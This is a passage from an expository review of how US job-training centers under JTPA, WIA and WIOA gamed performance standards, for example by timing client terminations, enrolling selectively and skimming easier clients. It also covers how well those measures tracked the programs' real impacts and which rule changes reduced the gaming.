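Centers could choose when a client officially left because job training has no natural end. A client might finish a course, fail to find work, and come back for help with interviews or for a second course. Her caseworker was in the best position to judge when she was done, so the law that preceded JTPA, the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act, let the centers set the date. In that law's last years, the Department of Labor tried out performance measures with no money attached. A client could count as a failure only after officially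 leaving, and Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, quote the department's finding that centers still listed some people as clients two or three years after last contact.

Under JTPA, a center had to release anyone who had received no services for 90 days. Barnow and Smith note that some commentators wanted a limit of 180 days or more.

### Ninety days to report a result

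To get the highest employment rate it could under this rule, a center would release a client on the last day of her training if she had a job that day. If she didn't, it would keep her case open and release her on the first day of any job she found in the next 90 days. It would report her as unemployed only if she found no job in that time. The center would have little reason to delay releasing a client who was already working, because she might lose the job. About a quarter of the clients who were employed when they left no longer had the same job three months later.

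*Measuring Government Performance* (Courty and Marschke, 1997) found that, in the records of the National JTPA Study, terminations of employed clients bunched on the day services ended, and terminations of unemployed clients bunched 90 days later. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) estimated that choosing the reporting date raised the centers' employment rate to 58.3 percent, from the 47.0 percent they would have had if they had reported every client on the last day of training.

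Centers could gain those 11.3 points without falsifying records, because the extra clients did have jobs on the day the center released them. The department had meant the 90 days to give centers time to place people, but the rule also let a center count each client at a good moment in that window. Someone who found a job in the tenth week and lost it in the eleventh counted the same as someone who kept a job for years.

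The gain was large enough to decide awards. For 1987, the department started from a standard of 62.4 percent for this measure and adjusted it for local conditions. Courty and Marschke give an example of an imaginary center whose adjusted standard is 56.6 percent. A center with the study's average results would have beaten that standard by choosing its reporting dates, and missed it by almost ten points otherwise. The 62.4 percent came from earlier years' results, which centers had achieved with the same 90 days, so a center that reported everyone on the last day of training would have looked worse than others that trained people no better.

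Barnow and Smith think these estimates probably understate the problem, because they treat the date services ended as fixed, although centers also had some control over it. If a client finished a course without a job, staff could keep her in services by assigning her to a job club, where people look for work as a group, in the hope that she would soon find a job. Barnow and Smith give this as a hypothetical example and cite no records or interviews showing that centers did it.

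### The last day of the program year

Because of the 90-day window, a center usually reached June 30 with some clients who had finished training and had no job but were still enrolled. It could release them that day and count them in the year just ending, or carry them into the next year. Courty and Marschke worked out which choice would earn a center the largest total award over the two years.

Let N be the number of clients the center has already released during the year, Nₑ the number of those who had jobs, S the standard, and n the number of unemployed clients in reserve. If the center releases n₁ clients from the reserve, its employment rate becomes Nₑ / (N + n₁). Setting this equal to S gives the largest number it can release and still pass:

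n₁ = Nₑ/S − N

Suppose the standard is 60 percent, and the center has released 90 clients, 60 of them employed, and has 20 unemployed clients in reserve. With 60 employed clients, it can release up to 100 in total and still meet the standard, so it releases 10 of the 20. Its rate falls from 66.7 percent to exactly 60, and it carries the other 10 clients into July. The table compares this center with two others that differ only in how many of the 90 had jobs.

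| Employed, of 90 already released | Rate before the last day | Released from the reserve of 20 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 77.8% | 20 | 63.6% |
| 60 | 66.7% | 10 | 60.0% |
| 50 | 55.6% | 20 | 45.5% |

With 70 employed, the formula gives 26. The center has only 20 in reserve, so it releases all of them and still passes. With 50 employed, it has already failed, and failing by a wider margin carries no extra penalty, so it releases all 20 to keep them from counting against it next year. Suppose 60 of next year's other 90 clients had jobs. If the center carried the 20 over and none found work, its rate would be 54.5 percent and it would fail again. Without them, its rate would be 66.7 percent.

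The formula applies in states like Georgia, which paid nothing extra for beating the standard. In a state like Illinois, where the award kept growing as results rose above the standard, a successful center would lose money by releasing unemployed clients in June.

The records fit the prediction. Centers released unemployed clients sooner if the clients had finished training in the last three months of the program year than if they had finished earlier. Centers that were far above the standard or well short of it released these late finishers sooner than other centers did.

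In *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems in JTPA*, Martínez-Moyano and Marschke put the same year-end rule into a computer simulation of a program that takes in 250 people a month. The simulated terminations resembled those in the 1997 study, so the rule is enough to produce the pattern, though a simulation can't show that real managers followed it.

### Why dates are clearer evidence than enrollment

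Enrollment figures alone aren't enough to tell whether a center chose job-ready applicants to raise its score or because they would benefit most. Termination dates are easier to interpret because the center chooses them, and changing the date on the form does nothing for the client.

Whether a center released an unemployed client in June depended on whether its employment rate for the year was just above the standard or far above it. That difference affected the center's chance of an award, but not the client's need for help. Caseworkers' continued help with the job search could explain why centers held unemployed clients longer than employed ones, but not why the June releases depended on the center's employment rate.

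Heckman and colleagues cite a similar study of private companies by Oyer (1998), who looked at comparable companies whose fiscal years end on different dates. Sales varied more at the end of a company's fiscal year, when it calculated its salespeople's bonuses, than in the middle.

This approach can detect only gaming that follows from the exact terms of a contract. Changing a date may also be one of the less harmful ways to improve a score, so Courty and Marschke tested whether the practice hurt clients.

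### What the timing cost clients

Courty and Marschke found three signs that managing termination dates hurt clients. Centers were more likely to cut training short abruptly in June than at other times of year. Clients who received training in June gained less in earnings from the program. Earnings gains were also smaller at centers that delayed more, measured by the average wait between the end of training and termination. They attribute this to the time staff spend tracking which former trainees have found work and, as the year closes, deciding whom to release, which leaves less time for training. On this evidence, the centers were gaming in the narrow sense, because clients were worse off when staff managed the dates.

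The evidence that this timing harmed clients is weaker than the evidence that it happened. Barnow and Smith point out that the comparisons of earnings gains are not experimental, since no lottery decided which centers delayed or who was in training in June. For example, a center in a town with few jobs might have many clients waiting out their 90 days and might also raise earnings less, even if its staff never thought about dates. Many schools also close for the summer in June, which could shorten some courses for reasons unrelated to the standards. Courty and Marschke partly addressed this problem by accounting for how close each center was to its standard at the end of the year. All their analyses point to some harm, which Barnow and Smith call surprisingly large. Some harm therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

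### Waiting for a better wage

The standard for average wages gave centers a reason to delay releasing some clients who already had jobs. If a client seemed likely to move to a better-paid job within the 90 days, the center could wait and report the higher wage. But if she lost her first job and did not find another, the center's employment rate would suffer. A center would therefore release most employed clients at once and wait only for those with good prospects of higher pay.

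Courty and Marschke tested this on clients who had a job when training ended and started work for a new employer before the 90 days were up. Centers were more likely to have released clients from the program during the first job if the second job paid less. Clients released after the second job began tended to have higher wages in it. One would expect this pattern if caseworkers knew something about their clients' next jobs and timed the releases accordingly.

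The wage evidence, like the employment evidence, comes from records, but it is easier to explain innocently. A caseworker who kept a case open to help a client find a better job would leave similar records. The wage test also has no equivalent of the year-end comparison, where a center's distance from its standard should not have affected a client's needs.

### Enrolling people once they had a job in sight

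Since only enrolled clients counted, a center could also improve its reported results by choosing when to enroll a client. Centers had a lot of freedom to do this for JTPA's first ten years. Barnow and Smith describe centers that helped people look for work without enrolling them. If someone found a job, the center would quickly enroll her, count her as a placement and release her. Waiting for an employer's agreement before enrolling on-the-job trainees had the same effect.

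Suppose a center helps ten people look for work and four find jobs. If it enrolled all ten at the start, its employment rate would be 40 percent. If it waits and enrolls only the four who found jobs, its rate is 100 percent for the same work, because its records omit the six people it failed to place.

The evidence for this practice comes mainly from interviews with clients. Kemple, Doolittle and Wallace (1993) interviewed people at 12 of the 16 sites in the National JTPA Study who had won a place by lottery but never enrolled. Of these people, 53 percent had received services anyway. Centers had referred 36 percent to employers for possible on-the-job training and had helped 20 percent search for jobs.

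The interviews show that centers often served people who would never appear in their results, but not why. On-the-job training can't begin until an employer agrees to it, so even a center that ignored its score would have made some referrals that never led to training. Still, the Department of Labor considered the practice enough of a problem to tighten the enrollment rules in 1992. Barnow and Smith don't estimate how much it raised scores. Any increase would be in addition to the 11.3 points from choosing termination dates, because that estimate covers only people whom centers had enrolled.

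### Calls before the thirteenth week

Choosing the termination date helped less with the 13-week measures the department added in 1988, because staff couldn't be sure who would still be working three months later. But they knew exactly when the follow-up would take place and could prepare for it.

In early 1994, Courty and Marschke sought to survey managers at the study's 16 centers by telephone. Three centers declined, and managers at 11 answered a question about influencing how long employers kept their clients. Nine of the 11 said caseworkers had begun to keep track of clients until the follow-up date. One center called clients in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check whether they were "ready for follow-up survey", and offered those without jobs counseling and help finding work. Another called in week 10 and urged anyone out of work to find a job by week 13. A third center paid for child care,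 transportation and clothing, but only until week 13. Some caseworkers also pressed employers to keep clients on until then.

Some of this probably helped clients. A parent who can't pay for child care may lose a job she could otherwise keep, and a call from a caseworker may get someone looking again. But the managers said they didn't contact clients after the third month, and so many clients are unlikely to have stopped needing help in the same week. The schedule makes more sense as a way to have clients employed on the day of the follow-up.

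The managers answered from memory, most of them without their records in front of them. They had little reason to invent practices that made their centers look calculating, so the practices they described were probably real. We can't tell from the survey how many clients kept a job because of the calls, or how much the scores rose.

Telephone follow-ups also allow selective surveying, in which a center tries harder to reach the clients who have jobs. Suppose 55 of 100 former clients are working. If the center reaches 50 of them but only 30 of the 45 who aren't, and leaves out everyone it didn't reach, it reports 62.5 percent employed instead of 55. Staff who had been calling clients for weeks would know whom to try hardest to reach. None of the answers Courty and Marschke list describes a center doing this, although managers would have had good reason not to mention it.

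## Did meeting the standard show that a program worked?

A center that reported every result honestly could still have a high employment rate because its clients would have found work without the program. To learn whether centers with high scores had real effects, researchers needed a separate estimate of those effects, which the National JTPA Study provided.

### Sixteen centers and a lottery

At 16 of the more than 600 training centers, a lottery split the applicants staff had accepted into two groups. The treatment group could enroll, while the center had to turn away the control group for 18 months. The lottery made the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody recorded, such as motivation, so the difference in their later earnings estimates the program's impact. Interviewers asked both groups about jobs and pay after about 18 months, and questioned a random subsample again at about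 30 months. The study took seven years and, by an estimate Courty and Marschke cite, cost over $21 million.

In the treatment group, 41 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women never enrolled. Heckman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in earnings by the share who enrolled. If the treatment group earned $600 more on average and 60 percent of it enrolled, the gain per enrollee would be $1,000. The correction assumes that people who never enrolled got nothing from the program, but interviews suggest that about half of them had received some service, so the corrected gains may be a little too large.

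The 16 centers volunteered. The organizers had tried to choose larger centers at random, but too many refused. The 16 resembled other centers on average but differed widely from one another. Staff recommended classroom training in an occupation for 6 percent of adults in Fort Wayne and 77 percent in Omaha. Heckman and colleagues consider the results suggestive for JTPA as a whole, but not definitive.

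### Scores and gains, group by group

Since the lottery can't show each person's gain, Heckman and colleagues sorted adults into 43 groups by traits recorded beforehand, such as schooling, welfare receipt, time since the last job, and training center. The groups overlap, and a person with complete records belonged to eight of them. For each group, the researchers estimated the program's average impact and calculated the average result on four JTPA measures. They then fitted a line for each measure, separately for women and men:

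impact = a + b × M

where M is a group's average on the measure. If the groups that scored well were also those that gained most, b would be positive.

The table gives the slopes for earnings, rescaled to differences one might see between groups, with standard errors in brackets. For example, if one group of men had an employment rate at termination 10 percentage points higher than another, its estimated earnings gain over 18 months was $254 larger.

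| Difference between groups | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points more employed at termination | −$12 (94) | −$207 (393) | $254 (138) | $367 (587) |
| 10 points more employed 13 weeks later | $151 (148) | −$187 (624) | $258 (249) | $1,872 (984) |
| $1 more in hourly wage at termination | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | $465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
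| $20 more in weekly earnings 13 weeks later | −$75 (176) | −$241 (731) | $135 (148) | −$415 (636) |

Heckman and colleagues fitted another 16 lines for the program's impact on the share of months people worked. Of all 32 slopes, 20 are negative, including 15 of the 16 for women. In the 2002 version of this work, they described the measures as "weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long run impacts".

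The evidence for "perversely" is thin. Even if the measures had no relation to impact, one or two of the 32 slopes would probably be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Only one is, and it shows that groups of women with higher wages at termination gained less in months worked over the first 18 months. The positive results for men are no stronger. Three of the slopes for men's employment measures are positive and significant at the looser 10 percent level, but a fourth is negative and also significant at that level.

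The evidence better supports a weak relation between the performance measures and program impacts. Differences in a measure never explained more than 12 percent of the variation in impacts between groups, and in 23 of the 32 cases they explained less than 3 percent. Some of that weakness reflects imprecise impact estimates for small groups, especially at 30 months, when the sample was less than a quarter as large. Still, the 18-month results for women are precise enough to make a strong relation unlikely. At the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, a 10-point increase in the employment rate at termination was associated with about $170 of extra gain per client. If the program had caused those ten extra jobs per hundred clients, and each job had paid even $500 a month for a year, the extra gain would have been $600 per client.

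Waiting 13 weeks to measure didn't generally help. Heckman and colleagues write that the share of variation explained nearly always falls when the later measures replace the earlier ones. But in their figures it falls in 10 of 16 comparisons, and for the employment measures it rises as often as it falls. Men's employment at 13 weeks has the largest positive slope in the table, but it had almost no relation to the program's impact on how many months men worked over the same 30 months.

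The measures often predict impacts at 30 months even less well than at 18 months, so the time trainees spend in class instead of at work doesn't seem to explain the poor predictions at 18 months. Even 30 months may be too short to see a program's full impact, especially for clients who go on to further study. Courty and Marschke add that training may make wages grow faster over a career, so a successful program might show no benefit in the first few weeks.

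### Effects the comparison would miss

The fitted lines describe clients whom centers had already accepted, under standards already in force. Heckman and colleagues give an example of a loss that would be invisible in such data. A program has two groups of clients and two services:

| Group | Classroom training: impact | Classroom training: score | Job-search help: impact | Job-search help: score |
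|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Staff who care about impact send group A to the classroom and group B to job search, for an average impact of 70 if the groups are the same size. If they care about the score instead, they send everyone to job search, and the average impact falls to 40. A researcher who later studies the program finds two groups with the same score and the same gain, and cannot tell that the impact on group A would have been 60 higher in the classroom.

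A benefit could be just as hard to see. If the standards made staff work harder and this raised every client's gain by $100, the line would move up but its slope wouldn't change. Heckman and colleagues know of only one study of this effect on effort in a program of this kind, Burgess and colleagues (2004), which found that performance incentives in a British government agency raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones. Barnow and Smith conclude that JTPA's standards did little to increase the program's effect on employment and earnings, though they call the evidence incomplete on important points.

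### Results from other programs

Heckman and colleagues found six other studies that compared short-run results with longer-run impacts. One was Cragg's comparison of work experience with earnings growth among young JTPA clients. Another, by Barnow (1999), used data from the National JTPA Study. Barnow predicted the program's impact on each person from that person's traits, and found at best a weak relation between the predicted impact and the person's earnings and hours worked in the tenth month after the lottery.

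Gay and Borus (1980) studied four programs that people entered between 1968 and 1970, including an early version of Job Corps, the federal program for disadvantaged young people. They estimated impacts by matching participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. No measure predicted earnings gains consistently across programs and groups, but changes in weeks worked and wages from before the program to after it predicted them much better than employment in the quarter after the program. This counts against the criticism of before-and-after measures, but because the study had no random assignment, participants' recovery from a bad spell could inflate both the measure and the estimated impact.

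The clearest positive result comes from Zornitsky and colleagues (1988), who analyzed an experiment that trained welfare recipients in seven states as home health aides. Higher employment and earnings after the program were associated with larger earnings gains, and the associations were statistically significant or close to it. Measures taken three months after clients left predicted these gains better than those taken on the day they left, but waiting until six months added little. The clients were similar, and all received much the same training for one occupation in high demand. Heckman and colleagues also doubt that many went on to further study, which would have lowered their early earnings. By contrast, a typical JTPA center offered several services to a much more varied group.

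Friedlander (1988) found mixed results in experiments on mandatory welfare-to-work programs in San Diego, Baltimore, Virginia, Arkansas and Cook County, Illinois. In most of them, groups with higher employment after the lottery also had larger earnings gains. But a group's employment didn't predict how much the program saved in welfare payments, which was another of its aims. Employment in the fourth to sixth quarters was little better as a predictor than employment in the second and third, and sometimes worse. WIOA's two employment measures use slightly different dates from Friedlander's, but these results give little reason to expect the later measure to predict a program's effects much better than the earlier one.

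### Ratings of Job Corps centers

Most of these studies compare groups of clients, but an official reading a score usually wants to know which centers do good work. A large experiment on Job Corps let researchers check directly whether scores identify those centers. Job Corps serves people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at its centers while they train. In the mid-1990s the Department of Labor rated each center on measures such as how many students completed a vocational course, how many found jobs and what they earned.

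From late 1994 to early 1996, a lottery assigned nearly 81,000 Job Corps applicants either to a group that could enroll or to a control group that could not for three years. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) followed a sample of about 15,400 people from both groups, using four years of surveys and nine years of tax records. Job Corps reduced crime and raised earnings in the first two years after students left, but the later data didn't show that the earnings gains lasted. A good rating system might have helped to locate the early effect.

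Intake counselors had predicted which center each applicant would attend, including applicants in the control group, who never attended one. *Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?* (Schochet and Burghardt, 2008) used these predictions to compare the students at each center with similar people who would have gone there. Students from highly rated centers did better afterward, but so did the control-group members whom counselors had expected to go to those centers. Overall, a center's rating had no association with its impact.

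*Analysis of Associations between Contemporaneous Job Corps Performance Measures and Impact Estimates* (Fortson and Schochet, 2011) tested whether the ratings would predict impact better if they were adjusted for the students each center served. At the top-rated third of centers, 19 percent of students had finished high school, compared with 15 percent at the bottom third, and fewer had spent the whole past year on food stamps. The researchers adjusted for these and many other differences, including local incomes and crime. The adjustment changed some centers' ranks, but the new ratings predicted impact no better than the old ones. The same was true for individual parts of the rating, for each of three years and for different types of center. *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?* (Schochet, 2014) used a statistical model to examine when such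 adjustments help, and again reported no correlation between ratings and impact in Job Corps.

Fortson and Schochet did find a positive correlation when they replaced the official ratings with students' outcomes from the follow-up survey. Some of it is probably an artifact, because a center's estimated impact is its students' average outcome minus the control group's. A center whose surveyed students happened to do well therefore scores high on both measures. The JTPA comparison had the same bias toward a positive relation, which makes its weak results more striking.

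The sample averages roughly 150 people per center, too few to measure any one center's impact well, and this noise could hide a modest relation between ratings and impact. Burghardt and Schochet (2001) reduced the problem by pooling centers. They compared centers that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with those that had stayed in the bottom third, and found no systematic difference in impact. The ratings and the students both date from the 1990s, so the result may not hold for how the government rates Job Corps now.

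### What happens when a measure starts to count

A weak relation between scores and impacts could mean that a measure was poor from the start, or that it was informative until centers had a reason to manipulate it. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, proposed detecting the second problem by comparing how closely the measure follows the real goal before and after rewards depend on it.

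In an invented example, three centers raise their clients' yearly earnings by different amounts. At first nobody rewards them for employment at 13 weeks.

| Center | Earnings gain per client | Employed at 13 weeks, before rewards | Employed at 13 weeks, after rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $200 | 50% | 62% |
| Y | $600 | 55% | 56% |
| Z | $1,000 | 60% | 61% |

Before rewards depend on the employment rate, the rate ranks the centers correctly. Once they do, center X starts calling clients in week 10 and paying their bus fares until week 13. Its rate rises by 12 points, which gives the worst center the highest score even though its clients gain no more than before.

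Courty and Marschke applied the test to JTPA's introduction of the 13-week measures and found evidence consistent with distortion. They stated the hypothesis more bluntly in an earlier version of the paper, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004): centers are gaming if the correlation falls once the measure is in use. In their chapter for Heckman and colleagues' book, they more cautiously call the result "some evidence".

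Researchers can use the test without catching anyone gaming the measure, but it can't show which practice weakened the correlation. It would also miss gaming that raised every center's score by the same amount, because the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. The correlation could also fall because the job market or the mix of clients changed in the same years. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and Praag, 2015) applied the test to measures of company profit used in pay contracts and added a difference-in-differences comparison, which can help with this last problem.

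Courty and Marschke's 2007 article on JTPA suggests that the 13-week measures partly reflected how good a center was at "quick fixes", such as transportation allowances. A center good at these could outscore one that had spent the money on training that did more to raise earnings years later.

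## Which changes to the rules reduced gaming?

Congress and the Department of Labor changed the scoring rules repeatedly after 1982, often because auditors or researchers had reported a way around them. For most changes, we know what officials wanted to stop but not whether centers stopped doing it. The evidence is best for the 90-day limit on keeping inactive clients enrolled and for incentives to serve particular groups.

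### Who counts

During JTPA's first ten years, a center could help people look for work and then enroll only those who found it. In 1992 the department told centers to enroll each person after a formal assessment and to count that person in their results after any substantive service, including help with a job search. A center could then no longer omit people it had helped but failed to place.

Staff could still turn someone away before the assessment, but at that point they knew much less about whether she would find a job. The rule should have made this kind of gaming harder. Barnow and Smith cite no comparison of enrollment before and after 1992, so the size of the effect is unknown. The problem also persisted or returned under WIA, which let people use self-service help, such as job listings, without registering. In 2002, officials in every state the General Accounting Office visited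 told the agency's auditors that local areas were registering few people, largely because staff worried about meeting their targets.

WIA's measure of finding work excluded anyone who had a job at registration, so centers got no credit on it for clients who left with the job they came with. WIOA's employment measures again count people who already have jobs when they enroll, so a center can gain by enrolling them unless its target rises to match.

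### When a client has left

Under the previous law, auditors had found that centers delayed releasing some clients for years. JTPA's limit of 90 days without services cut the longest delay to about three months. Terminations of unemployed clients bunched at the limit, which is a sign of gaming but also shows that centers obeyed it. Centers could still choose the termination date within those three months, which added an estimated 11.3 points to the employment rate.

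WIOA's regulations take away most of a center's choice over a client's exit date. A client exits after 90 days without services if the center has no more planned for her, and her exit date is then the last day she received a service. Self-service help and follow-up calls don't postpone her exit. A center can no longer wait for her to find a job and record that day as her exit date.

Staff can still change a client's exit date by adding a service. If her last service is on March 28, the state checks whether she is working between July and September, the second quarter after the one in which she left. One more counseling session on April 2 moves the check to October through December, when shops hire for the holidays. This takes more planning than filling in a date on a form, and staff can't know months ahead who will have a job. The rule should therefore leave much less room for gaming than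 before, though this conclusion comes from the rule's design, not from records of what centers have done since.

### A later check on clients' jobs

The department added its 13-week measures in 1988 after several of its own investigations found centers relying on quick placements that did not improve clients' skills. From July 1990 it dropped the measures taken at termination. At least one state, New Jersey, was already scoring centers in 1987 on whether clients kept their jobs.

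Centers responded by calling and helping clients until the thirteenth week and then stopping. They were still aiming at a single date, though it was later and harder to meet.

The best evidence on how changing the measures affected services comes from a 2002 study by Gerald Marschke, which Barnow and Smith review. Marschke used differences in the measures that centers in the National JTPA Study faced across states and years. For each client, Marschke predicted how she would score on every measure and how much she would gain from each type of service, then looked at which service the center gave her. When the measures changed, centers shifted toward services that would raise the new scores. Some of these shifts made the program more efficient and others didn't, so officials could change what centers did by changing the measures, but they couldn't rely on the change being an improvement.

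WIA and WIOA moved the check later still. By 2009, a WIA client who had a job in the first quarter after exit counted as having stayed in work only if they were also working in both the second and third quarters. A center can pay someone's bus fare for 13 weeks, but paying it for nine months would cost far more. However, a later check also makes managers wait longer to learn how they did, and it doesn't reliably bring the measure closer to a program's impact.

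### Wage records instead of telephone calls

As long as centers measured follow-up results by telephone, they could try harder to reach clients who were working. The department set minimum response rates and gave states a way to correct the results. Social Policy Research Associates' *Guide to JTPA Performance Standards for Program Years 1998 and 1999* (1999), written for the department, includes one worksheet for comparing response rates between groups of clients and another for adjusting the follow-up measures.

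To see how such a correction can work, suppose that 60 of 100 former clients had a job when they left and 40 did not. At 13 weeks, 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 are working, so the true rate is 55 percent. The center reaches 56 people in the first group, of whom 42 are working, but only 20 in the second, of whom 5 are working. It would report 47 out of 76, or 61.8 percent. If the state instead weights the employment rates among those reached, 75 and 25 percent, by each group's share of all 100 clients, the result is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 25, or 55 percent.

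This works only if the people the center reached are typical of their group. A caseworker who knows which of the 40 have since found jobs can still raise the score by calling those people first.

WIA and WIOA rely mainly on the wage records that employers file with states for unemployment insurance. Center staff don't choose whose records to check, so they can no longer improve their results by telephoning selectively. Barnow (2009), in *The Role of Performance Management in Workforce Investment Programs*, adds that records are cheap compared with a survey and don't depend on anyone's memory. The records miss self-employment and off-the-books work, and sometimes jobs in government or in another state. A center near a state border can therefore look worse than it is. Before WIA, states that piloted the records could adjust for such jobs with an additional worksheet, and the pilot still surveyed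 a 5 percent sample by telephone.

WIOA lets states use other evidence, such as pay stubs, for people whom the records miss. This makes the count more complete, but it also gives staff a reason to search only for clients who appear to be out of work. The jobs they uncover are real, but a center that searches harder will outscore an equally good one that doesn't. Quarterly records are also a coarse test of employment, because a few shifts can be enough to count someone as employed for the quarter.

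Using wage records removes the opportunity to survey selectively. Nobody knows how much this lowered reported results, because nobody had measured how much selective surveying had raised them.

### Dropping the cost per job

JTPA's cost measure was supposed to discourage waste. In practice it favored short, cheap services.

Dickinson and colleagues studied the effects of the performance standards in the late 1980s, using centers' annual reports and interviews with 30 local programs and 87 service providers in eight states. As Barnow recounts, they found that the employment and wage standards for adults generally had no unintended effects on clients or services, but the cost standards did. Centers in states that gave cost more weight served fewer people with serious barriers to work, and centers that worried about cost designed less intensive services. The cost figures also weren't comparable,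 since some centers paid for part of their training with money from other programs and so looked cheaper.

The department loosened the standard in 1988 and dropped it from July 1990. In August 1992 Congress repealed the requirement to measure cost and barred governors from basing awards on it. That ended any reward for a low cost per job. But the cost measure had also been the only federal measure that gave centers credit for helping more people, as Courty and Marschke point out. Suppose a center with $300,000 can choose between two plans:

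| Plan | Clients | Spending per client | Jobs | Employment rate | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search help | 100 | $3,000 | 60 | 60% | $5,000 |
| Classroom training | 50 | $6,000 | 35 | 70% | $8,571 |

The first plan scores better on cost, and the second has the higher employment rate. Once cost no longer counts, the center gets its best score by serving half as many people. Neither measure shows which plan has more impact. A center might even leave money unspent if it ran out of promising applicants. Mississippi had seen this problem by 1987, when it began reserving part of its award money for centers that spent at least 85 percent of their budgets.

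Dropping the cost measure removed a documented incentive to offer cheap services and strengthened the incentive to serve few people. Dickinson and colleagues' comparison of states that weighted cost differently is reasonable evidence that the measure did harm, but it doesn't show how services changed after 1990.

### Targets that allow for harder clients

Changes to what a center counts don't alter the advantage of having easy clients. For that, JTPA adjusted the standard itself. Every two years the department took results from centers across the country and used regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, to see which local conditions went with high or low scores. It then set each center's target:

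T = D + Σ βₘ(xₘ − x̄ₘ)

D is the national starting point. For each factor m, xₘ is the center's own figure, x̄ₘ is the national average, and βₘ is the weight from the regression.

In 1987 the target for a center's adult employment rate started at 62.4 percent and was adjusted for factors such as its clients and local unemployment. Each extra percentage point of clients on welfare lowered the target by 0.276 points. Courty and Marschke give the example of an imaginary center where 35 percent of clients are on welfare, against 29.8 percent nationally, which lowers its target by 1.4 points. An above-average share of Black clients lowers it by another 1.4, and local unemployment of 8.8 percent instead of 8.0 lowers it by half a point. They report a total adjustment of −5.77 points and a target of 56.6 percent, but the eight factors they list add up to only about −3.8. Either the list is incomplete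 or the target should be 58.6 percent. With the higher target, a center with the national study's average rate of 58.3 percent would have narrowly missed it even after choosing its reporting dates.

The six applicants from the earlier example show what a well-chosen target can do. Without adjustment, a center looks best when it serves A, B and C, although the program does most for D, E and F. Suppose the target is instead the employment rate each group would have had without help:

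| Clients served | Employed with help | Target: predicted rate without help | Result above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 79.0% | 71.7% | 7.3 points |
| D, E and F | 56.7% | 33.3% | 23.3 points |

The ranking reverses, because the score now equals the impact.

JTPA's formula did not do this, because the department had records only of people who had been through the program. Its regression predicted how similar clients did at other centers *with* help. If that prediction is perfect and the center is average, its target is 79.0 percent if it enrolls A, B and C and 56.7 percent if it enrolls D, E and F, and it meets the target exactly either way. The formula therefore removes the reward for choosing easy clients without adding one for choosing those who would gain most.

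To predict how participants would have done without help, officials need data on people who didn't get it. Barnow and Smith propose that the ordinary program use a lottery to assign a modest share of applicants to basic services only. The score would be the difference in results between those applicants and the rest. They admit that the samples might be large enough only for scoring whole states, or for averages over several years. They call this approach the ideal, and it comes closest to rewarding impact of the changes they suggest.

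The formula seems to have done what officials mainly wanted. Dickinson and colleagues found that, for the most part, JTPA's standards didn't penalize centers for having disadvantaged clients or a weak local economy. But the formula had technical faults. Several weights changed a good deal when other researchers used records of individual clients instead of averages for whole centers. The department sometimes dropped a factor because its weight had an unexpected sign. The formula also ignored the kind of service a client received, so centers got no allowance for offering long courses, though by 1998 the department was suggesting optional weights for this.

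Barnow also reports an objection on principle, that a lower target for centers with poorer clients may amount to expecting less for those clients. Critics make the same argument about schools. One alternative is to keep a single standard and give more money to the centers with the hardest job. Barnow still favors adjusting the targets, partly because it gives centers less reason to choose clients who will raise their scores.

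### What staff can see and the formula can't

A regression can adjust only for recorded facts. A caseworker who has talked to an applicant for half an hour knows more, such as whether her sister can look after her children. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011) call this hidden information. If officials lower the target for welfare recipients, staff will pay more attention to them but still pick the ones who are easiest to place.

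Suppose D, E and F are on welfare, A, B and C are not, and the formula uses no other information about them. Even if it correctly predicts each group's average chance of being employed without help, it sets the same target for all three people in a group.

| Applicant | Employed with help | Target | Apparent gain, in points | True impact, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 71.7% | 10.3 | 2 |
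| B | 80% | 71.7% | 8.3 | 5 |
| C | 75% | 71.7% | 3.3 | 15 |
| D | 70% | 33.3% | 36.7 | 20 |
| E | 55% | 33.3% | 21.7 | 25 |
| F | 45% | 33.3% | 11.7 | 25 |

The center now prefers anyone on welfare to anyone who isn't, which raises impact in this example. Within each group, though, it prefers the applicant with the best prospects, who gains least from the program. If many people of each type apply, it will fill every place with Ds.

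A center can also exploit the weights. JTPA's weight of −0.276 on welfare receipt implies that welfare recipients were about 28 percentage points less likely than other clients to leave with a job. Suppose a center finds recipients who are only 20 points less likely than its other clients to do so. Raising their share of its clients by 10 points then lowers its employment rate by 2 points but its target by 2.8. The center gains 0.8 points against its target without placing anyone it wouldn't have placed before.

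Caseworkers did respond to incentives of this sort. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, studied what happened when enrolling someone from a given group became worth more to a center. They call this value a shadow price because nobody pays it, and they used changes in it that the centers had not caused. When a group's shadow price rose, caseworkers enrolled more of its members, and the additional members did worse on the performance measures than the others from the same group.

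That second finding fits a center that had been taking each group's strongest applicants first and now had to accept weaker ones. Courty, Kim and Marschke conclude that enrollment incentives curb cream skimming between groups but still allow it within them. This is the strongest evidence that any rule reduced skimming, because it rests on changes in the incentive, not just a comparison of different places. However, it covers only who got in, not how much they gained. Whether the program's total impact rose depends on whether the favored groups benefit more from training, and the estimates from the National JTPA Study are too imprecise to settle that.

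### Extra credit for hard cases

By the late 1980s, states had begun rewarding centers directly for whom they enrolled, because they worried that the federal measures favored job-ready people. In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke examined had standards for serving groups such as high-school dropouts, older workers or minority youth. The group usually had to make up a given share of a center's enrollment, often based on its share of eligible people in the area. Minnesota, for instance, rewarded centers for the share of their clients who were on public aid.

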